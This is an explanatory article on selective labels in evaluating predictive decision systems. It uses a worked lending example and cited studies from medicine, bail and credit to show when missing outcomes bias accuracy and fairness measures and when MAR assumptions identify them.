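# Selective labels and missing outcomes in evaluating decision systems: when identification holds and when it fails

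## What are selective labels, and what does it take to identify a score?

Selective labels are outcomes recorded only if an earlier decision allowed them to happen or be measured. In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome a model tries to predict. Selective labels are a problem when someone wants to judge predictions or decisions by what happened afterwards, because the outcomes are known for only some cases.

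Lending is the standard example. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but it has only the application form for people it turned down. In bail hearings, a judge learns whether a defendant returns for the court date only if the defendant is released before trial. In medicine, hospital data show whether a patient's arteries are blocked only if the patient had angiography (an invasive X-ray of the heart's arteries). Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023) give these three examples in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, and list hiring, insurance, tax auditing and wildlife protection among other settings with the same problem. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) adds child welfare assessment and social media content moderation.

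The missing cases would do little harm if they were a random sample, but decision-makers choose cases deliberately. Banks try to lend to people who will repay, and doctors try to test people who are ill. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says the difficulty is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluators hope to improve.

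### Hidden outcomes and outcomes that never happen

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes two situations. In the first, every individual has a label, but the labels of rejected individuals stay hidden. Medical testing fits this case, since an untested patient either has a blocked artery or does not. In the second, acceptance creates the label, which is undefined for everyone else. Lending and bail both fit this case, since a loan that the bank never made cannot go into default and a defendant in jail has no opportunity to skip court.

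The difference hardly affects the arithmetic, because both situations leave the same gap in the data, and the framework of Valdrighi and colleagues covers both. But it matters a good deal for what an evaluator can do about the gap, because a hidden outcome can leave traces. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that only invasive testing confirms. For untested patients, they used major cardiovascular events within 30 days as a proxy. They note that the proxy is imperfect, because some missed cases lead to no such event and some events have other causes. It was still informative enough to signal a problem, since models that did well on tested patients ranked the untested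 ones worse than chance.

Evaluators have to define an outcome that never happened before they can estimate it. For example, whether a rejected loan applicant "would have defaulted" depends on the size of the loan, the interest rate and the state of the economy that year. Evaluators usually define the outcome as what would happen if the decision-maker accepted the case on the terms that accepted cases get.

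Some medical outcomes are of this second kind too. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observable recovery outcome. No later test can determine how the other patients would have fared. The paper relies on experts' guesses for them and applies the standard measures of accuracy to the patients whose outcome is certain.

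### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, and the only useful fact in its files is whether each applicant's income is steady or irregular. Loan officers accepted 90% of the 600 applicants with steady income, and 10% of those borrowers defaulted. They accepted 25% of the 400 applicants with irregular income, and 30% of those borrowers defaulted. A proposed automatic rule predicts repayment for applicants with steady income and default for those with irregular income, and the lender wants to know how often the rule would be right.

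| | Steady income | Irregular income | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 540 | 100 | 640 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Accepted and repaid | 486 | 70 | 556 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| The rule's prediction | repayment | default | |
| Correct predictions among accepted | 486 | 30 | 516 |

The covariates X are the recorded facts about a case that the evaluator can use, here the type of income. The outcome Y is what would happen if the lender accepted the case, with Y = 1 for default and Y = 0 for repayment. The rejection indicator R is 0 for the 640 accepted cases, whose outcomes the lender has seen, and 1 for the 360 rejected cases, whose outcomes it has not. The acceptance probability p(x) is the share of cases with covariates x that the lender accepted, which is 0.90 for steady income and 0.25 for irregular income.

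The score S measures how well a prediction or decision did on one case. For the lender's rule, S = 1 if the prediction matches Y and S = 0 if it does not. If Y is missing for a loan, so is S. S can also be missing when the correct answer is on file, because a model that declines to answer a question has no score on that question. Framing the problem in terms of S covers both kinds of missing score.

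We want to estimate the average of S over all applicants, including those the officers rejected. An estimate is a number computed from the available data and meant to approximate that average. The easiest estimate to compute is 516 correct predictions out of 640, or about 81%. But this is the rule's accuracy on accepted applicants, and the lender wants to use the rule on all applicants.

### What identification means

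The average the lender wants splits into a part it has seen and a part it has not:

E[S] = P(R = 0) × E[S | R = 0] + P(R = 1) × E[S | R = 1]

Here E stands for an average, P for a share of cases, and the vertical bar for "among cases with". With the lender's numbers filled in, this becomes

E[S] = 0.64 × 0.806 + 0.36 × E[S | R = 1].

Every term on the right-hand side can be computed directly from the files except the last, the rule's accuracy on rejected applicants, which they contain no information about.

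If all 360 rejected applicants would have repaid, the rule is right about the 60 with steady income and wrong about the 300 with irregular income, which makes 576 correct predictions out of 1,000. If all 360 would have defaulted, the rule is right about the 300 and wrong about the 60, which makes 816. The lender's files would be the same in both cases, so no analysis of those files alone can tell an accuracy of 57.6% from one of 81.6%. (Other assumptions about the rejected applicants give other accuracies, some of them outside that interval.) Balachandar and colleagues make the same point about medical testing, where, without further constraints, it is possible that all the untested patients have the disease or that none do.

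More data of the same kind would not help. With a million applicants in the same proportions, the lender would know the rule's accuracy on accepted cases to within a small fraction of a percentage point, but it would still lack outcomes for 360,000 applicants. Statisticians therefore distinguish sampling error, which shrinks as the number of cases grows, from identification, which concerns the uncertainty that would remain without sampling error. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind observed would determine a single value for it.

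By that test, the data alone do not identify the rule's accuracy. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states more generally that a model's average loss is not identified under selective labels without further assumptions. Any single figure for the accuracy over all applicants therefore rests on an assumption about the rejected ones, even if that assumption is unstated.

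An evaluator who can accept a set of possible answers needs weaker assumptions than one who needs a single answer. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the best trade-offs that any algorithm could achieve between accuracy and fairness to two groups. If they assume that selection depended only on recorded facts, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection, they get a single answer, which econometricians call point identification. If they leave the selection process unrestricted, they can still narrow the answer to a set of possibilities for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, which is called partial identification. This can be enough to act on. In some cases, they can construct a replacement algorithm that is more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes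 would have been.

### Why the outcomes are missing

What an evaluator may conclude about the rejected cases depends on why the decision-maker rejected them, and statisticians sort the possibilities into three classes.

Outcomes are missing completely at random (MCAR) when rejection is unrelated to anything about the case. The accepted cases are then a random sample of all cases, and the 81% would be a fair estimate. The lender's table rules this out, because officers accepted 90% of one group and 25% of the other, whereas random selection would have accepted both groups at about the same rate.

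Outcomes are missing at random (MAR) when, among cases with the same X, the score is independent of whether the lender rejected the case. The name is slightly misleading because MAR allows rejection to depend on X to any degree. MAR would hold for the lender if the officers accepted a quarter of the applicants with irregular income and chose them at random.

Outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR) when rejection still carries information about the score after the evaluator accounts for X. Suppose the officers met the applicants and rejected those who seemed evasive about their debts. The 300 rejected applicants with irregular income would then probably have defaulted more often than the accepted ones did. Evasiveness would be an unobserved confounder, a factor absent from X that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved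 Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) traces the identification problem in selective labels to such confounders.

Doctors see many things that may not be recorded in the dataset. Balachandar and colleagues give the examples of how much pain a patient is in and how sick the patient looks. Such information can make tested patients very different from untested patients with the same ECG. When a patient has a reassuring ECG but goes for invasive testing anyway, the doctors usually have some other reason to worry. Schubert and colleagues simulated this with disease that sometimes doesn't show on the ECG but produces other clinical signs that prompt testing. For patients with the lowest-risk ECGs under the most selective testing policy, the stated probabilities imply that the odds of this invisible disease are about six times as high among tested patients as among all patients with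 that ECG, and about a fifth as high among untested patients.

The lender can check MCAR against its table, but not MAR, because officers who drew lots could produce exactly the same counts as officers who judged character. The case for MAR has to come from knowledge of how the officers worked and what they could see.

A second condition, positivity (also called overlap), requires every kind of case to have a chance of acceptance above some fixed positive minimum. The lender meets this condition, since even applicants with irregular income had a 25% chance. A bank that never lends to the unemployed does not, and it has no repayment records for them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections for sample selection often fail under selective labels, even when there are no unrecorded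 factors. They can fail, for example, when nobody accepts anyone from a particular group.

### How four fields came to the problem

The problem is much older than the name "selective labels". The terms for missing data come from statistics. In 1976, Donald Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to be missing, and he called the central condition "missing at random".

Economists met the same problem in wage data, because a survey can record wages only for people who have jobs. In 1979, James Heckman addressed it by modeling selection and outcome together, allowing for unrecorded factors that affect both. In 1989, Charles Manski asked what one could learn from the data without assuming that much, which led to ranges instead of single values. More recently, Balachandar and colleagues built a model of disease risk for tested and untested patients and proved that Heckman's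 model is a special case of it.

Researchers in diagnostic medicine call this problem verification bias. They evaluate a cheap test by comparing its results with those of a definitive one, but the definitive test may be a biopsy or an angiogram, which doctors are reluctant to order for someone whose cheap test came back negative. Ill patients whom the cheap test missed therefore tend to be left out of the comparison, so the test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, looks better than it is. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, tends to look worse, because healthy patients it cleared are left out too. Schubert and colleagues trace this literature to work by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein in 1978 and by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes in 1983.

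In credit scoring, methods for filling in the outcomes of rejected applicants are called reject inference. In the version that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* describes, the analyst fits a model of default to the accepted applicants and then treats its predictions as the outcomes of the rejected ones. For the lender above, each rejected applicant with irregular income would get a 30% chance of default. The method is convenient, but it assumes that rejected applicants default at the same rate as accepted ones with the same X, and whether they do is what the evaluator most needs to know.

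These fields still use different words for the same conditions. Economists' "selection on observables" and statisticians' "ignorability" or "unconfoundedness" mean roughly what MAR means here.

The phrase "selective labels" comes from Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), whose paper *The Selective Labels Problem* brought the question into machine learning. They wanted to know whether algorithms predict better than the people who currently make the decisions, but those people's decisions had determined which outcomes were observed. Their set-up allowed for judges and doctors who act on information missing from the data, so they could not assume MAR. Instead, they used the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others and let through cases that a stricter colleague would have stopped.

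## How far do scores computed on accepted cases mislead?

The lender's rule was right about 80.6% of the accepted applicants. How far that figure is from the rule's accuracy on all 1,000 depends on how closely acceptance goes together with the rule being right, and the relation is exact:

E[S | R = 0] − E[S] = Cov(S, 1 − R) / P(R = 0)

1 − R is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a rejected one. Cov stands for covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. Here it is positive if accepted cases tend to score higher than rejected ones and negative if they tend to score lower. The average score on accepted cases differs from the average over all cases by the covariance of score and acceptance, divided by the acceptance rate.

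The proof is short. Multiplying every case's score by 1 − R keeps the scores of accepted cases and turns the others into zeros. The average of that product over all cases, divided by the share of accepted cases, is the average score of the accepted cases. Therefore

E[S | R = 0] − E[S] = (E[S × (1 − R)] − E[S] × P(R = 0)) / P(R = 0),

and the expression in brackets is the covariance. The result is pure algebra, so it holds whatever the reasons for rejection were. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, use it for large datasets that cover only part of a population.

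Suppose that the lender's rejected applicants default as often as accepted ones with the same type of income. This is MAR, which the lender cannot check. Then 60 of the 600 applicants with steady income and 120 of the 400 with irregular income would default, and the rule is right about 540 + 120 = 660 of them. Its accuracy is 66%, which is 14.6 percentage points lower than its accuracy on accepted applicants. The formula gives the same gap, since the covariance is 0.516 − 0.66 × 0.64 = 0.0936, and dividing by 0.64 gives 0.146.

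Under the same assumption, the gap would be zero if the rule were equally accurate for both types of income, however selective the officers were. It would also be zero if the officers had accepted applicants at random. But the rule is correct for 90% of applicants with steady income, whom the officers usually accept, and for only 30% of those with irregular income, whom they usually reject. A rule that was most accurate for the people the officers reject would look worse on accepted cases than it is. The officers used only information in the files, so a large error can arise without hidden information.

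Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expresses the gap as the product of three factors: the correlation between score and acceptance, the square root of the ratio of rejected to accepted cases, and the standard deviation of the score (how much it varies from case to case). The number of cases is not one of them. When the accepted share is small, even a tiny correlation can greatly reduce accuracy. Meng estimated that in a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With a correlation that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The lender's correlation is much larger, at 0.41, but its second factor is smaller because it accepted 64% of its applicants.

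An evaluator cannot use the formula to calculate the gap from the files. In *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, Flygare and Hedlin make this point about surveys, where the nonresponse that causes the bias also makes the covariance hard to estimate.

### Which measures shift, and which way

Accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, so evaluators usually look at other measures too. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of defaulters the rule flags. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of repayers it flags, which equals one minus the specificity. Precision is the share of flagged applicants who default.

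| | On the 640 accepted | On all 1,000, if rejected applicants default like accepted ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 516 / 640 = 80.6% | 660 / 1,000 = 66.0% |
| Recall | 30 / 84 = 35.7% | 120 / 180 = 66.7% |
| False alarm rate | 70 / 556 = 12.6% | 280 / 820 = 34.1% |
| Precision | 30 / 100 = 30.0% | 120 / 400 = 30.0% |

The accepted cases flatter the rule on accuracy and false alarms, make its recall look far too low, and get its precision right.

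Each of these measures is an average of right-or-wrong scores over a group of applicants, so the covariance formula applies within that group. For recall, the group is defaulters. The officers accepted 54 of the 60 defaulters with steady income, all of whom the rule misses, but only 30 of the 120 with irregular income, all of whom it catches. Misses are therefore overrepresented among the accepted defaulters, which makes recall too low. The false alarm rate is too low for a similar reason, because the officers rejected three quarters of the repayers whom the rule wrongly flags.

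Precision is an average over flagged applicants, who all have irregular income and all had the same 25% chance of acceptance whether or not they would default. Acceptance is therefore unrelated to the score within this group, and the covariance is zero. It is zero only because the officers and the rule relied on the same fact. If the flagged group had contained both safer and riskier applicants, and the officers had preferred the safer ones, the measured precision would have been too low.

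Missing outcomes also don't bias precision if every flagged case has a known outcome. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) simulates how reviewers check algorithms that search health records for patients with some condition. The reviewers check every patient the algorithm flags, but only some of the others. Ignoring that difference badly biased other measures of performance but didn't affect precision.

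Verification bias distorts recall (sensitivity) in the other direction, because doctors follow up patients whom a test flags, whereas lenders reject applicants who look risky. *Deep-Learning Algorithm for Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules* (2026) includes an analysis of a molecular test for cancer in thyroid lumps, where surgery gives the definitive diagnosis. Surgery had settled the diagnosis for 111 of 112 lumps that tested positive, but for only 55 of 292 that tested negative. After a correction that counts each of those 55 as about five lumps, the test's estimated sensitivity fell from 0.81 to 0.45, and its specificity rose from 0.38 to 0.76. The corrected sensitivity is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.69.

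*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) compares different kinds of selection using 10,000 simulated patients and a model that gives each one the correct probability of illness. Across all patients, the model's accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision were all 0.75. When patients whose illness was hard to predict were more likely to have a recorded outcome, all four measures fell to 0.63 among patients with recorded outcomes. They rose to 0.85 when patients whose illness was easy to predict were more likely to have a recorded outcome.

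When selection depended on the outcome itself, sensitivity and specificity stayed correct but precision did not, which is the reverse of the lender's case. Precision was 0.61 when healthy patients were twice as likely as ill ones to have an outcome on file, and 0.86 when ill patients were twice as likely. Sensitivity stayed correct because it is an average over ill patients only, and here they all had the same chance of selection. Accuracy also stayed correct, but only because sensitivity and specificity happened to be equal. No measure stays correct under every kind of selection, so an evaluator has to know something about how the decision-makers chose cases before trusting any of these scores.

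### Clinical models scored on tested patients

Clinical studies often report the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so random ranking gives 0.5. Counting ties as half, the lender's rule has an AUC of 0.62 on accepted applicants and 0.66 on all applicants, so the accepted cases understate its AUC even though they overstate its accuracy.

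A model can also cause the selection that distorts its own score. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict whether a common blood test would come back abnormal, and evaluated each on 10,000 tests from 2020. They then simulated an alert that advises doctors not to order a test when the model predicts the result with near certainty, and removed the results of the tests that the alert would have prevented. The remaining tests were mostly those whose results were hard for the model to predict. On these, the AUC was up to 20% too low, although the model had not changed. A hospital that monitored this figure might scrap a model that still worked. In the simulation, doctors obey every alert, so the distortion would probably be smaller in practice.

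Schubert and colleagues used data from the emergency department of an American teaching hospital, where 2,157 patients had cardiac catheterization (an invasive test) within 10 days and 42,671 had neither that nor a stress test. The researchers adapted three existing ECG models to predict which catheterized patients would get a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterized patients, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUCs for major cardiovascular events within 30 days ranged from 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance.

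That drop does not measure the effect of selection alone, because the outcome changed along with the patients. Only a second set of models, which the researchers trained on patients from a hospital in Chongqing, China, was scored on the same outcome, 30-day events, in both American groups. The model for acute coronary syndrome as a whole had an AUC of 0.573 among catheterized patients and 0.517 among untested ones. The model for heart attacks with a fully or almost fully blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, had a higher AUC among untested patients (0.709, against 0.633), while the model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had a lower one (0.310, against 0.402). With the outcome held fixed, the differences are below 0.1 and go in both directions. These figures are still hard to compare, because catheterized patients may have received treatment that prevented some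 events.

The evidence that some models rank untested patients backwards is stronger. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth with the lowest scores for unstable angina had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to patients whom doctors tested despite a reassuring ECG, because a model trained on these patients can learn to treat a reassuring ECG as a sign of disease. In their simulation, where 70% of cases did not show on the ECG and doctors tested mainly the patients who looked ill, a model with perfect risk estimates for tested patients had an AUC of 0.38 among untested ones.

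They also tried to correct the simulated model by giving more weight to tested patients who resembled the untested. Weights based on the ECG alone left the AUC at 0.38. Weights that also used the clinical signs behind the doctors' decisions raised it to 0.64. This kind of adjustment is limited by how completely the data record what the decision-makers saw.

### Counting rejected cases as good outcomes

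Another mistake is to keep the rejected cases and record them as good outcomes. If the lender recorded all 360 rejected applicants as having repaid, the rule's measured accuracy would be 57.6% and its measured false alarm rate 40.4%. Recall would stay at 35.7%, because the change adds no defaulters. Precision, which is correct when computed on the accepted cases, would fall from 30% to 7.5%. A default is recorded only if the officers accepted an applicant who would default, so the recorded default rate for applicants with irregular income is the true rate multiplied by the acceptance probability, or 30% × 25% = 7.5%.

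Treating missing outcomes as negative is common in medicine, though a lender would be unlikely to do it. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that many models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, learn from data in which untested patients count as not having it. Researchers usually justify this by saying that a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction who get tested. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) warns that the confusion can carry over into publications and medical databases, where a finding nobody checked for can look the same as one a doctor ruled out.

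The error does more harm when decision-makers accept groups at different rates. Suppose the 400 applicants with irregular income form two groups of 200, each with a 30% risk of default, and the officers accepted 80 from the first group and 20 from the second. If the lender records the rejected applicants as having repaid, the default rate appears to be 12% in the first group and 3% in the second. The rule then seems four times as precise for the first group, although the risk is the same in both. Computed on accepted applicants alone, the default rate would be the correct 30% for each group.

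Chang and colleagues call unequal testing rates disparate censorship. They use "undertesting" for the more specific case in which patients at equal risk have unequal chances of getting a test. A model trained on the resulting labels may underestimate the undertested group's risk and recommend even fewer tests for that group.

They also showed that undertesting one group creates no gap in the model's performance if the two groups have the same mix of recorded characteristics and the same link between those characteristics and disease, because the model then cannot tell the groups apart. In simulations where one group was at higher risk, undertesting that group opened a gap that grew with the amount of undertesting. Undertesting the lower-risk group hardly mattered, and the AUCs of the two groups never differed by more than 0.01. Gaps also appeared when the signs of disease differed between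 groups and doctors did not account for those differences when deciding whom to test.

Chang and colleagues compared testing rates for Black and White patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of American hospital records, using 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. For seven of nine common tests, Black patients were significantly less likely to get the test. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove undertesting, because the comparison does not match patients by risk.

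*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* proposes a remedy for models trained on such records. The method replaces each untested patient's "negative" label with the model's current estimate of that patient's risk. It then refits the model so that predicted risk, multiplied by the estimated chance of testing, agrees with the recorded labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In simulations and in a sepsis task built from real clinical data, this reduced the bias between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk. But the method assumes that the recorded facts capture what drives the disease, and it provides no information about kinds of patients who are never tested.

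### Fairness gaps among accepted people

Leaving out the rejected cases avoids false negatives in the records, but it can hide unfairness completely. Equality of opportunity, a common standard of fairness, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan regardless of group. If rejected applicants default like accepted ones, the lender's officers accepted 486 of the 540 applicants with steady income who would repay (90%) and 70 of the 280 with irregular income who would repay (25%), a gap of 65 percentage points. Among accepted applicants, however, the acceptance rate is 100% in both groups by definition, so the measured gap is zero.

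Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this happens under any decision policy. They also consider two other standards, equal repayment rates and equally accurate decisions across groups, and prove that meeting either one among accepted people does not guarantee meeting it overall. For example, a lender could accept applicants with similar repayment rates from two groups whose overall repayment rates are very different.

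They then measured the consequences in a simulated lending market based on real credit scores, where a borrower's score goes up after repayment and down after default. Four learning algorithms given only accepted applicants' outcomes produced true gaps in opportunity between 0.30 and 0.41. One of them, POCAR, is designed to penalise unfairness, but the gap measured among accepted applicants was always zero, so the penalty had no effect. Its true gap was 0.37, about the same as the 0.38 of an algorithm designed without regard to fairness. When the researchers gave POCAR everyone's true outcomes, the gap shrank to 0.05, although the lender's earnings fell by more than a quarter.

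The effect was much smaller under the other two standards. In a simulation of bail decisions that used equal accuracy, POCAR's gap was 0.06 without the missing outcomes and 0.08 with them. In a simulation of school admissions that used equal pass rates, the gap was 0.14 without them and 0.12 with them. The large effect in lending therefore seems to come from using equality of opportunity, a standard on which the accepted cases carry no information.

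## When can accepted cases stand in for rejected ones?

The 66% accuracy calculated above for the lender's rule assumes that rejected applicants would default as often as accepted ones with the same type of income. This is the MAR assumption, which statisticians write as

S ⊥ R | X.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the condition is equivalent to P(R = 1 | S, X) = P(R = 1 | X). If you already know an applicant's type of income, learning whether the rule's prediction was right doesn't help you guess whether the officers said no.

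The rule uses only X, so among applicants with the same X, its score depends only on Y. If the outcome is MAR, the score is therefore MAR too. Estimating an average requires slightly less than full independence. It is enough for accepted and rejected cases with the same X to have the same average score.

### From accepted cases to the whole population

Let m(x) be the average score of accepted cases with covariates x, or E[S | R = 0, X = x]. Positivity ensures that this average exists for every kind of case. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, give the standard proof that m(x) is all an evaluator needs:

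1. The average over all cases equals the average for each kind of case, weighted by how common that kind is: E[S] = E[E[S | X]].
2. Under MAR, acceptance makes no difference to the average score within a kind: E[S | X] = E[S | R = 0, X] = m(X).
3. Therefore E[S] = E[m(X)].

The lender can compute the right-hand side using only the scores of accepted applicants and the mix of all applicants. The same proof works for the default rate, with Y in place of S. Steady-income borrowers defaulted 10% of the time and irregular-income borrowers 30%, so the default rate over all applicants is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. Among accepted applicants, it is 84 out of 640, or 13.1%.

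This is the regression form, named after the method that analysts usually use to estimate m(x). The weighting form gives the same answer by a different route:

E[S] = E[(1 − R) × S / p(X)]

Here each accepted case counts 1/p(x) times and each rejected case counts as zero, where p(x) is the share of cases with covariates x that the lender accepts. Accepted cases with covariates x have an average score of m(x), so the average of (1 − R) × S over all cases with those covariates is p(x) × m(x). Dividing by p(x) leaves m(x), and averaging over all cases gives E[m(X)] again.

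Each borrower with steady income in the lender's files stands for 1/0.9 (about 1.1) applicants, and each borrower with irregular income stands for 1/0.25, or four. With these weights, the 54 and 30 recorded defaults become 54/0.9 + 30/0.25 = 60 + 120 = 180 out of 1,000, or 18% again. The rule's 486 and 30 correct predictions become 540 and 120, a total of 660, which gives the 66%.

The two forms are equal whether or not MAR holds, because MAR is needed only for the step from E[m(X)] to E[S]. If a lender gets 18% from both, the agreement helps confirm its arithmetic but is not evidence that MAR holds.

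Real files have many covariates, and few cases match on all of them, so analysts have to estimate m(x) or p(x) with a statistical model. The regression and weighting forms can then give different estimates. Choe and colleagues point out that the regression form doesn't use the pattern of missing scores, and the weighting form doesn't model how scores vary with X. A doubly robust estimator combines the two, so that accuracy in one model reduces the effect of errors in the other, but it relies on MAR as much as either form does.

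*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the argument to a population with no recorded outcomes yet. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a town where 30% of applicants have steady income and 70% have irregular income. If each type defaults as often there as at home, the default rate will be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%. The weighting form needs a second weight for each borrower, equal to the share of that borrower's type in the new town divided by its share at home. In experiments on intensive-care records, an estimator that made both corrections tracked a model's true error more closely than methods that made only one. The extension also assumes that the link between X and the outcome is the same in both places, which the evaluator can't test directly.

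### What makes MAR true

A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, makes MAR easier to judge. In the simplest graph for the lender, arrows run from income type to both the officers' decision and default. Default and income type together determine the score. The decision and the score are connected only through income type, so they are independent among applicants with the same income type, and MAR holds.

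Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, illustrate this with a school survey in which some students' weights are missing. If students lost their questionnaires, no variable has an arrow into the missingness, and the data are MCAR. If teenagers of certain ages refused to answer out of rebelliousness, the arrow comes from age, which the school has on file, so the data are MAR. If obese students withheld their weight out of embarrassment, the arrow comes from weight itself, and the data are MNAR.

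Loan officers can't react to a default that hasn't happened yet, so the problem in lending comes from causes of default that officers can see but that aren't recorded. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) draw the graph for this case by adding an unobserved confounder with arrows to both the decision and the outcome. The path it creates between decision and outcome stays open when X is held fixed.

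Suppose that 250 of the 400 applicants with irregular income were evasive about their debts at interview and 150 were frank. Evasive applicants would default 60% of the time and frank ones 20%. The officers accepted 10% of the evasive applicants and half of the frank ones:

| Irregular income | Evasive | Frank | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Accepted | 25 | 75 | 100 |
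| Accepted and defaulted | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Rejected | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 135 | 15 | 150 |

The last column matches the lender's files, with 100 accepted and 30 defaults. But 50% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, against 30% of the accepted ones. If the officers had recorded who was evasive, the lender could have added this to X, and the weighting form would give the true number of defaults among the 400, which is 15/0.10 + 15/0.50 = 180. Without that record, it gives 120.

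For MAR to hold, the files must record the factors that affect both the decision and the outcome. They can omit an officer's bad mood, which affects who gets a loan but not who repays, and a layoff two years later, which affects who repays but could not have influenced the officer. Schubert and colleagues write that patient characteristics, clinicians' judgment and the available resources all drive medical testing. A shortage of testing slots does not violate MAR if it is unrelated to how ill the patients are, but clinicians' judgment can, because it can draw on unrecorded signs of illness.

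Adding more facts to X usually helps, but it can also do harm. Suppose the files show which applications went to a second officer. Strict branches send every application to a second officer and reject more people. Lenient branches send only those with tangled debts, which make default more likely but don't affect the decision. Among applications that went to a second officer, all those from lenient branches have tangled debts, so they are more likely both to be accepted and to default. Adjusting for whether an application went to a second officer therefore creates a link between acceptance and default that was absent before. Mohan and Pearl note that some statisticians recommend adding extra variables to make MAR more plausible, and that others have warned against adding them indiscriminately.

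MAR is safest to assume when the decision process could not have used anything outside X. Liu and colleagues describe a rule that computes an acceptance probability from the recorded facts and then draws a random number to decide. MAR is similarly guaranteed when a model declines to answer questions in held-out test data, because the model has no access to the correct answers. It is not guaranteed when people who meet the applicants make the decisions, because they could use information outside X.

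### How MAR fails in practice

D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending (very small loans). The company could use its records of loan officers' decisions to see what happened when the model was stricter than the officers, but not when it was more generous. D'Amour writes that people in such systems may rely on unrecorded "intangibles", which prevent an unbiased estimate of the missing outcomes.

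Judges have the same kind of private information. A bail file lists the charge and prior convictions, but the judge also sees the defendant in court. If a judge releases people who seem reliable, and they are in fact more reliable, released defendants will be better risks than detained ones with identical files. A judge's skill at assessing defendants can therefore make MAR fail. Impressions that don't help predict the outcome don't violate MAR, however strongly they influence the decision.

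Sometimes someone other than the decision-maker also selects. Rambachan and colleagues point out that a bank observes repayment only if it approves the applicant and the applicant then takes the loan. Researchers may understand how the bank decides but often know much less about why applicants decline. Suppose the lender's officers drew lots to make offers to 160 of the 400 applicants with irregular income. A hundred took the loan, and 30 of them defaulted. The other 60 found cheaper credit elsewhere, and only 6 of them would have defaulted on this loan. The default rate among everyone who got an offer is 36 out of 160, or 22.5%, and because the officers drew lots, this is also the expected rate for all 400. If MAR holds for applicants with steady income, the overall default rate is 15%. The formula still gives 18%, even though the officers chose at random. The applicants' own choices make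 the pool look too risky, which is the opposite of the bias that arises when officers spot bad risks.

Bail can involve a second selection, based on whether the defendant can pay. American judges can release defendants outright or set money bail, and *Psychological AI* notes that money bail often means jail for people too poor to pay it. A defendant's finances may also affect whether they get to court, for example if poorer defendants have more trouble with transport. If so, a file with everything the judge considered but nothing about finances would still be inadequate for using released defendants to stand in for jailed ones.

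A related problem arises in treatment studies when neither who receives the treatment nor whose outcome is observed is random. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) calls this a "double selection problem". Each selection needs its own independence assumption, and the two assumptions must be justified separately.

In other cases the information exists, but not in the evaluator's data. Liu and colleagues mention interviews, free text, documents and unlogged history as "soft information" that can make MAR fail. This is the easiest failure to repair, since someone can read the notes and code their contents.

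### Two populations with the same records

Suppose that the rejected applicants would in fact default more often than accepted ones with the same income type, at 20% for steady income and 50% for irregular income. The lender's records would look exactly the same as under MAR:

| | MAR holds | Rejected applicants are riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and defaulted | 84 | 84 |
| Accepted and repaid | 556 | 556 |
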